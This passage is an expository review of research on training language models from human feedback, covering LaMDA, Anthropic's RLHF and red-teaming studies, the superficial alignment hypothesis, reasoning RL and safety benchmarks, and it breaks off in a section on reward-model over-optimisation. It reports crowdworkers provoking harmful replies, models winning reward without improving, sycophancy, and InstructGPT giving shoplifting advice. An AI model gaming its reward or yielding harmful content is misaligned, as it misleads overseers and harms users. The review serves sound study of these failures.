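In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) gave the same fine-tuning to three of Google's conversational models, with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, talked to a LaMDA model, and other crowdworkers rated whether each reply made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. (Answering "I love Eurovision" with "Me too" makes sense but isn't specific.) They also marked replies that broke any listed safety rule. Each rating concerns a single reply, so this is human feedback but not preference data.

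Google did not use reinforcement learning. The ratings entered the process in four steps:

1. The model learned to predict the ratings, which appeared in its training data as extra text after each reply.
2. In a conversation, the model writes several candidate replies, and the system discards those with a low predicted safety rating.
3. The system ranks the rest by predicted quality, giving three times as much weight to making sense as to being specific or interesting, and sends the best one.
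4. The predicted ratings also picked out 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of pretraining dialogue, and the model learned to imitate them.

Crowdworkers used a search tool to check factual claims in the model's replies and rewrote the replies where necessary. The model then learned to imitate the searches and the rewritten replies. All of this labelled data came to less than 0.001% of the pretraining data.

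The table gives the percentage of replies with each quality before and after fine-tuning. A reply counts as grounded if a known source supports its factual claims, and that row covers only replies that make such claims.

| Quality of replies | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion | 137 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes sense | 76.6 → 81.8 | 79.1 → 88.0 | 80.2 → 92.3 |
| Specific | 46.5 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 77.4 | 49.8 → 79.0 |
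| Interesting | 10.8 → 23.4 | 11.3 → 22.2 | 15.8 → 25.7 |
| Safe | 84.8 → 93.8 | 87.5 → 93.5 | 88.0 → 95.2 |
| Grounded | 45.0 → 53.0 | 47.1 → 64.6 | 57.9 → 73.2 |

The smallest model with fine-tuning did better than the largest model without it on every measure except groundedness. The largest model had also trained on about six times as much text, so on the other measures a small amount of labelling helped more than extra parameters and text combined.

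Fine-tuning on human feedback raised scores for making sense by 5 points in the smallest model and 12 in the largest. It raised groundedness by 8 points in the smallest model and at least 15 in the others, so on both measures feedback helped the largest model more than the smallest. The gain in specificity was about the same at every size, and the gain in interestingness shrank slightly as size increased. Fine-tuning removed about 60% of the unsafe replies from the smallest and largest models and about half from the middle one, so the safety benefit showed no consistent trend with size.

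Thoppilan and colleagues concluded that size alone improves quality but does little for safety, though their figures show a less clear difference between the two. Between the smallest and largest pretrained models, safety rose by 3.2 points, specificity by 3.3 and making sense by 3.6. Only groundedness rose a lot, by 13 points, perhaps because larger models can memorise more uncommon facts. They suggested that a model without fine-tuning might have to be several orders of magnitude larger than 137 billion parameters to make sense as often as the fine-tuned one. Extending a straight line through their figures gives a model more than a million times larger, which isn't a reliable forecast but does show how little size was contributing.

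Part of the improvement in groundedness came from access to search. In the largest model, training on the quality and safety ratings raised groundedness from 57.9% to 67.9%, and training with the search tool added another 5 points.

Crowdworkers also talked to LaMDA in two roles, as Mount Everest answering questions about itself and as a music recommender. They judged 65% of the fine-tuned model's messages as Everest helpful, compared with 18% of the pretrained model's. For music, the figures were 57% and 31%. The pretrained model kept to its role as Everest almost as well as the fine-tuned one (85% of messages against 91%), although its only prompt was a one-line greeting. A short prompt was therefore enough to set the role but not to make most of its answers helpful. The search tool gave the fine-tuned model an advantage here too, because a helpful message had to contain correct information.

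### What small models lose and large ones gain

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested RLHF on seven Anthropic models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model that offered two replies at every turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful one. A reward model learned from both sets of choices.

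This experiment isolates the effect of preference data better than the InstructGPT study did, because nobody wrote demonstrations for it. Each policy started from a base model already trained to behave as if given Askell and colleagues' prompt of 14 invented conversations, and all further training was reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers preferred the trained models at every size. Their ratings of both the trained and starting models rose with size along roughly parallel lines. On the scale that Bai and colleagues used, this means that a trained model would be preferred to its own starting model about equally often whether it was small or large. By this measure, the benefits of size and feedback add together.

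RLHF lowered the small models' average score on standard tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, which was the alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues had worried about. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did. RLHF also lowered the small models' programming scores and raised those of the large models, although the feedback contained hardly any code. Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could mislead people about alignment training in large ones.

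Anthropic's researchers expected part of the explanation to be that larger models forget less of what they know during fine-tuning. That can't be the whole explanation, because plain PPO lowered the scores of the largest InstructGPT model, which had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest. Some of that loss came from the demonstrations OpenAI's model had also been trained on.

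The feedback may have suited the large models better, because almost all the comparisons were between replies from models with 52 billion parameters. A small policy writes quite different replies, and the reward model was trained on few like them. The test format also listed the possible answers in the prompt, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones, so the change from loss to gain may look more sudden than it was.

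RLHF improved large models' scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with model size, whereas the early base models had become less truthful as they grew. The crowdworkers' instructions stated that "lying isn't helpful", which probably contributed. But Bai and colleagues didn't expect the crowdworkers to check many facts, and noticed that they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The researchers doubted that RLHF was the best way to make models honest.

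Two of their programming results also limit the case for feedback. On ordinary programming problems, a prompt with a couple of examples improved the largest base model slightly more than RLHF did. And when the prompt contained buggy code, the RLHF models did no better than the models they started from. Chen and colleagues' main evidence that Codex was misaligned was its tendency to write worse code after buggy examples, and feedback on conversations evidently did not reduce this kind of failure.

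### Deliberate attempts to provoke harm

A model that behaves well in ordinary conversation may still give in to someone who is trying to make it misbehave. In a study of this kind of testing, called red teaming, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get a harmful reply out of Anthropic's models. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and came in four kinds:

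- a base model with one example conversation in its prompt
- a base model with the 14 well-mannered conversations in its prompt, or trained to behave as if they were there
- a version of the prompted model that wrote 16 replies, of which the crowdworker saw only the two that a reward model scored as least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF against the same kind of reward model

The crowdworkers didn't know which model they were talking to. After each conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers also recorded the reward model's score for the most harmful reply.

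According to the paper's abstract, the RLHF models became increasingly difficult to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds showed no trend. The reward model's scores show this pattern, but in the crowdworkers' ratings, none of the four kinds clearly improved with size. The reward model's scores are a questionable measure for RLHF models, because RLHF trains models to raise those scores, and larger models might just be better at raising them.

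When three other people reviewed a sample of the conversations the crowdworkers had rated, they often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Agreement among the reviewers and the original raters was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this inconsistent, a real improvement could go undetected.

If the trend in the scores is real, size and feedback are complements here, since size without feedback didn't help. But models that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to provoke at every size, and the RLHF model only caught up at 52 billion parameters. Both methods used the same human comparisons, so that data could already help a small model a lot. Ganguli and colleagues thought that the models that chose among replies were harmless mainly because they were evasive. Evasion takes little ability, which may be why greater size didn't help them.

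The well-mannered prompt did not clearly protect models against these attacks, although it had made large models less toxic in Askell and colleagues' tests. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the fixed sentence openings in the earlier tests were less adversarial than a person's repeated attempts. Human comparisons gave models protection against these attacks that neither larger size nor a good prompt had provided.

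### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Evasion is sometimes a good response to harmful requests, but it rarely helps with ordinary questions. Zhou and colleagues studied how evasion of ordinary questions changes as developers scale models and train them further. They tested models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and editing short texts, using 15 wordings of the prompt for each task. They classified answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant answer can be a refusal or text that doesn't address the question.

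In nine pairs of models, the base model and the further-trained model had the same pretraining, so they can be compared directly. Six pairs come from the BLOOM family, whose developers fine-tuned them on a mixture of tasks without using human preferences. Only the three Llama 2 pairs, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, involve RLHF, which Meta combined with other safety training.

The further-trained models gave more correct answers, and their results depended less on the wording of the question. They also avoided questions much less and gave more wrong answers. Suppose a base model gets 30 out of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and avoids 40. After further training, it might get 50 right, get 45 wrong and avoid 5. Its accuracy would rise by 20 points, but the share of its failures that were wrong answers rather than avoided questions would rise from 43% to 90%.

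Scaling the base models had a similar effect to further training. Larger models gave more correct answers but also considerably more wrong ones, so neither scaling nor further training corrected this fault in the other. Even the best models sometimes failed on easy questions, so people could not rely on any model family at any level of difficulty.

Base models mostly avoided questions by accident, so the loss of avoidance was less serious than it sounds. For example, GPT-3 responded to the moon prompt with four more requests, which would count as avoidance even though it wasn't caution. Still, a user can see at once that such a reply has failed. A plausible wrong answer is harder to notice, and people in a separate part of the study often accepted wrong answers as correct.

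This is only weak evidence about RLHF. The shift from avoidant to wrong answers was less pronounced in the Llama family, which includes the only matched pairs trained with preferences. Zhou and colleagues suggested that developers had usually trained models not to hedge. But OpenAI told its labellers to reward expressions of uncertainty, and InstructGPT hedged too much. The instructions to labellers may therefore matter more than the method. The comparison also includes no models newer than 2023 and leaves out models that use external tools or elaborate reasoning.

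### More text before fine-tuning

More pretraining text produces a better base model, but *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where it produced a worse fine-tuned model.

In one experiment, researchers used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers had published copies from several points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy on the preferred replies from the conversations that Bai and colleagues collected, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, copies with more pretraining performed steadily better, up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the copy with 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy with 2.3 trillion, and also worse on several standard tests. Overall, it was only about as good as a copy with half as much pretraining.

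Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, which damages some of what pretraining taught it, and they found that a change of the same size does more damage after longer pretraining. To show this, they trained much smaller models from scratch on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the parameters. With a fixed amount of noise, more pretraining at first made the noisy models better. Eventually the damage from the noise grew faster than the models improved, and more pretraining made the noisy models worse.

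A simple mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network learns the patterns in its pretraining data one at a time, strongest first, and call the strength of the nth pattern σₙ. Learning that pattern lowers the loss by σₙ², but it also gives the noise something new to damage. With noise of variance γ² in a two-layer linear network of width d, the damage comes to 2dγ²σₙ. The net change in the noisy model's loss is then:

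2dγ²σₙ − σₙ² = (2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ

Learning a pattern of strength σₙ improves the noisy network as long as σₙ is greater than 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 in damage, while learning one of strength 0.4 lowers the loss by only 0.16 and adds 0.2. Once the remaining patterns are weaker than 2dγ², further pretraining still improves the original network but makes the noisy one worse.

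Developers can limit the damage by changing the model's parameters less during fine-tuning, but the model then learns less from it. The KL penalty in RLHF involves a similar compromise, although it limits changes in the model's answers rather than its parameters. Mixing pretraining text into fine-tuning, as Ouyang and colleagues did, might also help. Springer and colleagues mentioned this kind of remedy but did not test it.

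The decline did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the smaller model began to decline at around 2,500. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, which Springer and colleagues did not establish, a 7-billion-parameter model would begin to decline at about 17 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, so the question matters in practice to developers of small models.

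Their result also concerns imitation, since they trained only on the preferred response in each comparison, used no reward model and left reinforcement learning for later work. It shows that more pretraining text can make a model harder to adapt, so more text may not always add to the benefits of later training. To find out whether it changes the value of preference data in particular, researchers would have to run the same preference training on versions of a model with different amounts of pretraining and compare each with its own SFT baseline.

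### More feedback and better judges

Collecting more comparisons brings diminishing returns. In the 2020 summarisation study, each doubling of the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about one percentage point, and each doubling of its parameters raised it by nearly two. Bai and colleagues found roughly the same pattern for conversations, where accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of both quantities.

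The kind of feedback can matter more than the amount. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons and varied the split between helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained on only one kind did much worse than guessing on the other, and adding parameters did not solve this problem. If someone wants help with a bank robbery, the more helpful reply is usually the more harmful one, so a reward model trained only on helpfulness will score it higher.

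Larger reward models could not make up for a missing kind of feedback, but when the data covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, scale helped them learn the two conflicting standards from an uneven mixture. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model and by only 1.5% for the largest.

A few labels can also make up for a large difference in model size. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests by measuring how far a model's internal response to a request was from its responses to ordinary ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model with 52 billion parameters reached about 0.85 without seeing any harmful examples. With ten examples, a model 1/4,000 the size, with 13 million parameters, reached 0.86, and the larger model reached 0.94. However,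 these labels marked harmful requests, not preferred answers, and spotting a harmful request is much easier than answering it well.

Comparisons also help more when they involve a model's recent answers. Bai and colleagues trained two policies to be helpful, each on about 44,000 comparisons. One set came entirely from conversations with the starting model. The other was split evenly among conversations with the starting model, with a model that chose its best reply from several, and with RLHF models that the team updated about once a week. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. But better answers are harder to tell apart. The final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the starting model and 67% accurate on those from the updated models.

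In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used a fixed reward model to train GLM policies with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. The larger policies gained less from RLHF, which makes model size and feedback look like substitutes.

This seems to contradict Bai and colleagues, whose trained models beat their starting points by the same margin at every size. The reward models may explain the difference. In one set of experiments, Bai and colleagues trained policies of every size against a reward model with 52 billion parameters, so no policy was larger than its reward model. As the policies moved away from their starting points, the reward also rose at about the same rate at every size. A fixed reward model may detect improvements in a small policy's answers but miss them in a much larger policy's. The larger policy probably avoids the obvious mistakes already, so the remaining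 differences between its answers are harder to judge.

The tasks also differed, as Hou and colleagues concentrated on mathematics, science and code. Their reward model learned both from preferences and from labels marking answers as right or wrong, so their result does not reflect human judgement alone. Large policies could also have gained less because they had less room to improve.

Other ways of enlarging the RLHF stage brought modest gains. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model and four sampled answers per prompt, PPO raised the 9-billion-parameter policy's average on five tests from 50.7 to 52.3. Increasing the number of sampled answers per prompt from one to four helped most. Increasing it to 16 added little and made the policy noticeably worse on a test of general conversation. Training for longer kept raising the reward but hardly improved the results, an early sign of over-optimisation.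 A larger reward model helped, as did more data to train it, especially data that covered new prompts instead of more answers to the same ones.

Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining. Their conclusion concerns adding more to an existing RLHF stage, so it is compatible with the large gains that other teams got from their first few thousand labels. But it does mean that the reward model has to improve along with the policy, through more parameters, new comparisons or both, or the benefit of feedback will shrink as the policy grows.

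## Whether feedback adds ability or directs ability already there

A model may answer better after preference training because it has learned to do something new, or because it now does more often what it could already do. In the second case, the base model limits what feedback can achieve, and raising that limit requires something else, such as better pretraining or imitation of a stronger model.

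### Counting attempts

A practical test is to give the base model a better prompt or more attempts. If it then produces a good answer, the ability was already there. Chen and colleagues used much the same standard when they asked whether Codex was incapable or misaligned.

Suppose a model answers a question well 10% of the time. The chance that 16 attempts all fail is 0.9^16, or about 19%, so the chance of at least one good answer is about 81%. A judge who always recognised the good answer could raise the model's score from 10% to 81% without adding any ability. If preference training raised the model's score on a single attempt to 81%, users would no longer need to generate 16 answers and pick a good one, but the model might not have gained any new ability.

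An average score doesn't show how many questions a model can solve. A model that scores 10% on a set of 100 questions might get every question right a tenth of the time, or it might always get the same ten right and always fail the other ninety. With 16 attempts at each question, it would solve about 81 at least once in the first case and still only ten in the second. Researchers therefore have to count successes on each question separately.

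They also have to limit the number of attempts, because a program with no ability would eventually produce the right answer by chance. One that picked tokens at random from a list of 65,536 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^48 attempts.

Kirk and colleagues' comparison of RLHF with best-of-16 sampling amounts to a small test of this kind for human preferences. Best-of-16 did better on Reddit posts, so RLHF added nothing there that sampling more answers and choosing among them with a reward model could not. RLHF did better on general instructions. It may have added some ability there, but 16 attempts may also have been too few, or the reward model may have ranked good answers too low.

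### OpenAI's evidence from its own models

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it suggested thinking of the training as something that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. OpenAI reasoned that the training had little opportunity to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

That is a reasonable guess but weak evidence, because a little training can greatly improve a model's performance on a narrow task. The argument is also dated. If SemiAnalysis is right that post-training took 55% of the computing at Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2026, nobody can now claim that a finished model's post-training was too small to teach it much. The part that uses human preferences may still be too small.

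OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tests this more directly by comparing GPT-4's scores before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams, including school subjects, law school admission and wine knowledge. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. The prompts contained worked answers to similar questions, so the base model could apply its existing abilities without RLHF.

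Scores on individual exams moved more than the average did. Thirteen rose and fifteen fell, by about 5.5 points on average. AP Chemistry rose by 13 points and AP Microeconomics fell by 13, but the microeconomics exam had only 30 questions, so its fall amounts to four answers. Chance could explain much of the variation. The comparison also leaves out essays and other free-response questions, which is a bigger limitation. OpenAI excluded them because it thought its method for those questions would favour a model that follows instructions, and RLHF should help most with following instructions.

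RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, where the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, the RLHF model chose "yes" rather than the answer the proverb gives. A model that does well on biology exams was presumably trained on text saying that old dogs can learn, so the base model's weak score looks like a failure to use what it had learned. However, OpenAI had not checked whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

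GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training. The base model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but the post-trained model's did not. *Safetywashing* reports a similar pattern across models, with calibration error 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Training that only reweights answers could have this effect. If it raises a model's confidence from 60% to 92% on questions where the model is right 60% of the time, the model gives the same answers as before but is now badly overconfident. Askell and colleagues counted calibration as part of honesty, so by their criteria post-training made GPT-4 less honest in this respect.

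These changes are not all due to human preferences. OpenAI also used extra demonstrations, and GPT-4 supplied part of the reward by grading answers against written rules.

### A thousand demonstrations, or three

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, generalized the idea of unlocking into the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough to align a model. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations and no preference data, then had crowd workers compare its answers with those of other models on 300 prompts.

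The workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. These figures count ties in LIMA's favour. LIMA and text-davinci-003 also had different pretraining, so LIMA's advantage may have come from LLaMA. Training LIMA further on comparisons and measuring the change would have tested what preference data adds.

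LIMA's data also contained human preferences, in the form of readers' votes. Four hundred of the examples came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and Zhou and colleagues took only the top answer to each question, provided it had a score of at least ten. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, training on Stack Exchange answers without the quality and style filters lowered the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more examples of the same kind hardly helped. The thousand demonstrations worked partly because many readers had already voted on which answers were better.

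LIMA did less well when it had to judge whether to answer a request. Its training data had 13 examples of full or partial refusals. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. Ten prompts are too few to estimate the rate reliably. Still, it makes sense that a model could learn a helpful tone from a few examples and need many more to learn which requests people think it should refuse.

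#### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, studied which tokens alignment training changes. They had Llama 2 7B Chat write an answer. At each position, they gave its base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

Across 1,000 prompts, the chat model's token was also the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The models agreed on most of the words that carried facts. They disagreed mostly on words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and did so less often as the answer went on.

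These percentages overstate how similar the two models are. The base model always had the chat model's text as context, which kept its predictions closer to the chat model's. On its own, it might have started with another question, as GPT-3 did with the moon prompt, and continued from there. One disagreement every four or five tokens is also a lot when a single token can turn "I can" into "I cannot". Counting all tokens equally ignores how much each one matters, and next-token prediction has the same weakness as a way to train an assistant.

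The second half of the study avoids this problem because the base models had to write whole answers. Lin and colleagues gave them the same general instructions and three example answers for every question, a method they called URIAL. They scored 1,000 answers for qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. With URIAL, strong base models matched or beat their fine-tuned versions, including Llama 2 70B Chat, which had been trained with both demonstrations and RLHF. Judged by whether a better prompt could match it, that training had added little ability detectable in these scores.

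But Lin and colleagues had to know what a good answer looks like to write the prompt. They noticed that people preferred the way ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered, and rewrote their examples in a similar style. The rewritten answers acknowledged the question, listed points in detail and closed with a summary and any safety warning. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been trained on human preferences. Once comparisons have shown what people like in an answer, three examples can apparently get another base model to do much of it. Developers may then need fewer new comparisons, but they would still rely on those already collected.

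### How much of alignment is superficial

The hypothesis is hard to test because its terms are loosely defined. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis have relied on different kinds of findings. Some findings showed that a model needs few examples, others that it needs few parameter changes, and others that a prompt is enough. Critics have made use of the lack of definitions for "knowledge" and "capabilities".

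Its proposed definition draws on algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The definition concerns how much information someone has to add to a pretrained model before it does a task well. By this measure, the rankings behind InstructGPT were a small addition, since they would fit in 76 kilobytes. A small addition can still be essential, just as a safe stays shut without its combination of a few digits.

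Some results, however, count against the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that a handful of examples taught a model the right style for mathematics problems, but its accuracy kept rising with more examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated changes in a model's output style from everything else it learned in alignment training. Restyling was enough to make models safer and less toxic, but it fell short of full alignment training on school mathematics and TruthfulQA, so training had changed more than the wording on those tasks.

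Rising accuracy doesn't prove that the model has gained a new ability, because the extra examples might just make it more likely to produce correct solutions that it previously produced one time in twenty. To rule this out, researchers would have to give the base model many attempts at the same problems.

Lambert questions whether "superficial" is a fair word for style. He argues that style is bound up with what a text conveys, which is why a retelling of familiar history such as *Sapiens* can become a bestseller. He shows how two versions of Tülu 3 70B explained what RLHF is. The version trained only on demonstrations wrote four dense paragraphs, while the version with preference training gave similar information at greater length, with headings and numbered points.

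His argument is about the value of preference training and is compatible with the hypothesis. Some readers will understand the structured answer and give up on the dense one, even if the base model could have written both. For a company deciding whether to pay for comparisons, that difference may be all that matters. But his argument doesn't show that preference training makes a model able to explain things it couldn't explain before.

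Lambert also warns that developers can push this training too far. Alibaba reported that DPO improved its early Qwen models' human ratings but lowered their scores on standard tests, a loss like the alignment tax on InstructGPT. The developers of Olmo 3 had versions that scored higher on chat but released one that was better at mathematics, code and reasoning. The evidence that preference training can suppress useful abilities is at least as good as the evidence that it can create them.

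### Rewards for correct answers

The largest tests with repeated attempts come from another kind of reinforcement learning, in which software checks whether an answer is correct. Many people thought this training taught models new ways to reason. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after training. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

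The trained models solved more problems than the starting models when given one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version after 128 attempts. Tests on code and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

Training can raise one score and lower the other. Suppose a base model solves problem A 50% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B.

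| | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, average of A and B | 26% | 96% |
| Trained model, average of A and B | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model is more useful to someone who asks only once, but it no longer finds a solution that the base model could find over many attempts.

To check whether the base models were getting right answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems the models could solve. The base model had at least one attempt with sound reasoning on 24 of its 25 problems, and on five of six competition problems. It also assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems.

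By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at any number of attempts. This fits the reweighting formula, under which an answer that the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero. A reward can reinforce an answer only after the model produces it, but imitation can introduce one from another model.

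Yue and colleagues' result makes it less likely that human preferences add much reasoning ability, although they did not test human feedback. A human comparison of answers gives less information about which solution is correct than a reliable checker does. RLHF also usually includes a KL penalty, and when they added one to their training, the model did about as well when given one attempt and much worse when given 128.

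These results may not generalise far, because the models had at most 32 billion parameters and, for code and images, the starting models had already been through instruction training. The test also depends on how many attempts researchers allow. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it will probably look incapable after 256. Training that raised its success rate to 50% would then seem to have created an ability, even if it only made an existing solution more likely. The distinction would matter little in practice, since nobody would have found the solution without the training.

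*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can add reasoning ability when training arranges problems by difficulty. There is good reason to expect this to help, because a model can't learn from rewards on a problem where every attempt fails, but practice on easier problems may make some attempts at the harder one succeed. Yue and colleagues had blamed existing methods for exploring too little, and left open whether much longer training would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. So the dispute is about what a particular training method can achieve, and their 2025 result doesn't set a permanent limit on reinforcement learning.

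### What safety benchmarks measure

If feedback mostly directs existing ability, a good measure of alignment should capture something that a measure of ability doesn't. *Safetywashing* examined whether common safety benchmarks do this. It combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, a weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then compared 26 chat models' rankings on this score with their rankings on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to rank lower on safety.

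| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises what people consider wrong | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | A model judges its conversation to be good | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | The public votes for its answers | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to get round its refusals | −31% |
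| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. TruthfulQA, ETHICS and MT-Bench therefore rank chat models much as another ability test would.

Scaling alone would probably raise the first four scores. The pattern is weaker but still clear in base models, where the correlation was 70% for TruthfulQA and 64% for MT-Bench, and some of the best base models did better on MT-Bench than many chat models. Scaling would probably do little for equal treatment. More capable models did somewhat worse against jailbreaks, and they did worse on sycophancy and dangerous knowledge. These last tests are therefore more useful for checking whether alignment training has achieved something that a larger model would not have, although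 human preferences may not be what improves the results.

Feedback can contribute a lot even when scores correlate highly with capability. If feedback added 20 points to every model's score on a test, the models would still rank in the same order and the correlation would be just as high. On TruthfulQA, scores rose more steeply with capability among chat models than among base models. This would be expected if later training helped capable models more, as Bai and colleagues found with RLHF.

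### Alignment research or product development

OpenAI presented InstructGPT as alignment research. Its announcement called the new models the first application of the company's alignment research to its product.

Critics reply that people prefer competent assistants, so training a model on those preferences mostly makes a better product. *Safetywashing* partly supports this, concluding that a company can raise its scores on alignment benchmarks without making its models safer. That is a serious problem with the benchmarks, but it does not show what the training does.

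In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) assessed both positions. He was partly judging his own work, having led the OpenAI team behind the 2020 summarisation study. He thought the early research was valuable because more ambitious ways to supervise AI need the same components, especially a reward learned from a judge whose time is expensive. He also thought researchers learn more about how a simple method fails once someone has built it. He expected RLHF to fail eventually because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions, and he did not think progress on RLHF automatically counts as progress on alignment.

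Christiano addressed the charge that RLHF sped up the development of powerful AI. He thought RLHF had little effect on revenue at the time because imitation worked "nearly as well". He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent.

Commenters on his post agreed much less about this. One credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and estimated that ChatGPT alone had effects on AI research equivalent to about $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved, that ChatGPT was easy to use, and that supervised training on good conversations would have worked about as well. The commenter later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a product that had suffered from the lack of RLHF, but this relied on someone's guess about how Microsoft had trained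 it. Others noted that text-davinci-002 and 003, the obvious pair to compare, might also differ in their pretraining data.

The published experiments address only part of this argument. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its SFT model suggests that "nearly as well" overstates how well imitation works, at least with OpenAI's demonstrations. *LIMA* suggests that better demonstrations would have narrowed the gap. Neither result can show how investment would have changed if OpenAI had released a chatbot without RLHF.

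More data also cannot decide whether directing a model's existing ability is alignment research or product development. If a model could already identify what its user wanted and provide it, training that makes it do so improves its alignment by Chen and colleagues' definition and also gives the customer a more capable product. The same win rate supports both descriptions. They differ only where good behaviour makes a model less useful to the person asking, as when someone wants help with a theft. InstructGPT did badly on that test, giving advice on stealing from a grocery store.

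## Where training for approval makes behaviour worse

Preference training rewards approval, which works because people usually approve of better answers. Approval and quality diverge when the reward model mispredicts the judge, when the judge makes a mistake or can't check the answer, and when the model is later used in situations no judge saw. Training can then make the model better at winning approval but no better, or even worse, at doing what people wanted.

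A fault of this kind counts against preference data only if the feedback caused it. If a larger base model trained without feedback has the same fault, the feedback merely failed to fix it.

### Pushing a reward model too far

The 2020 summarisation study plotted the first over-optimisation curve, in which predicted reward kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less. Every point on such a curve takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model as the judge instead. Their "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT study. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They optimised a policy against each smaller model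 and checked the policy's answers with the gold model.

They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R, set to 0 for the starting policy, followed a different formula for each method of optimisation:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

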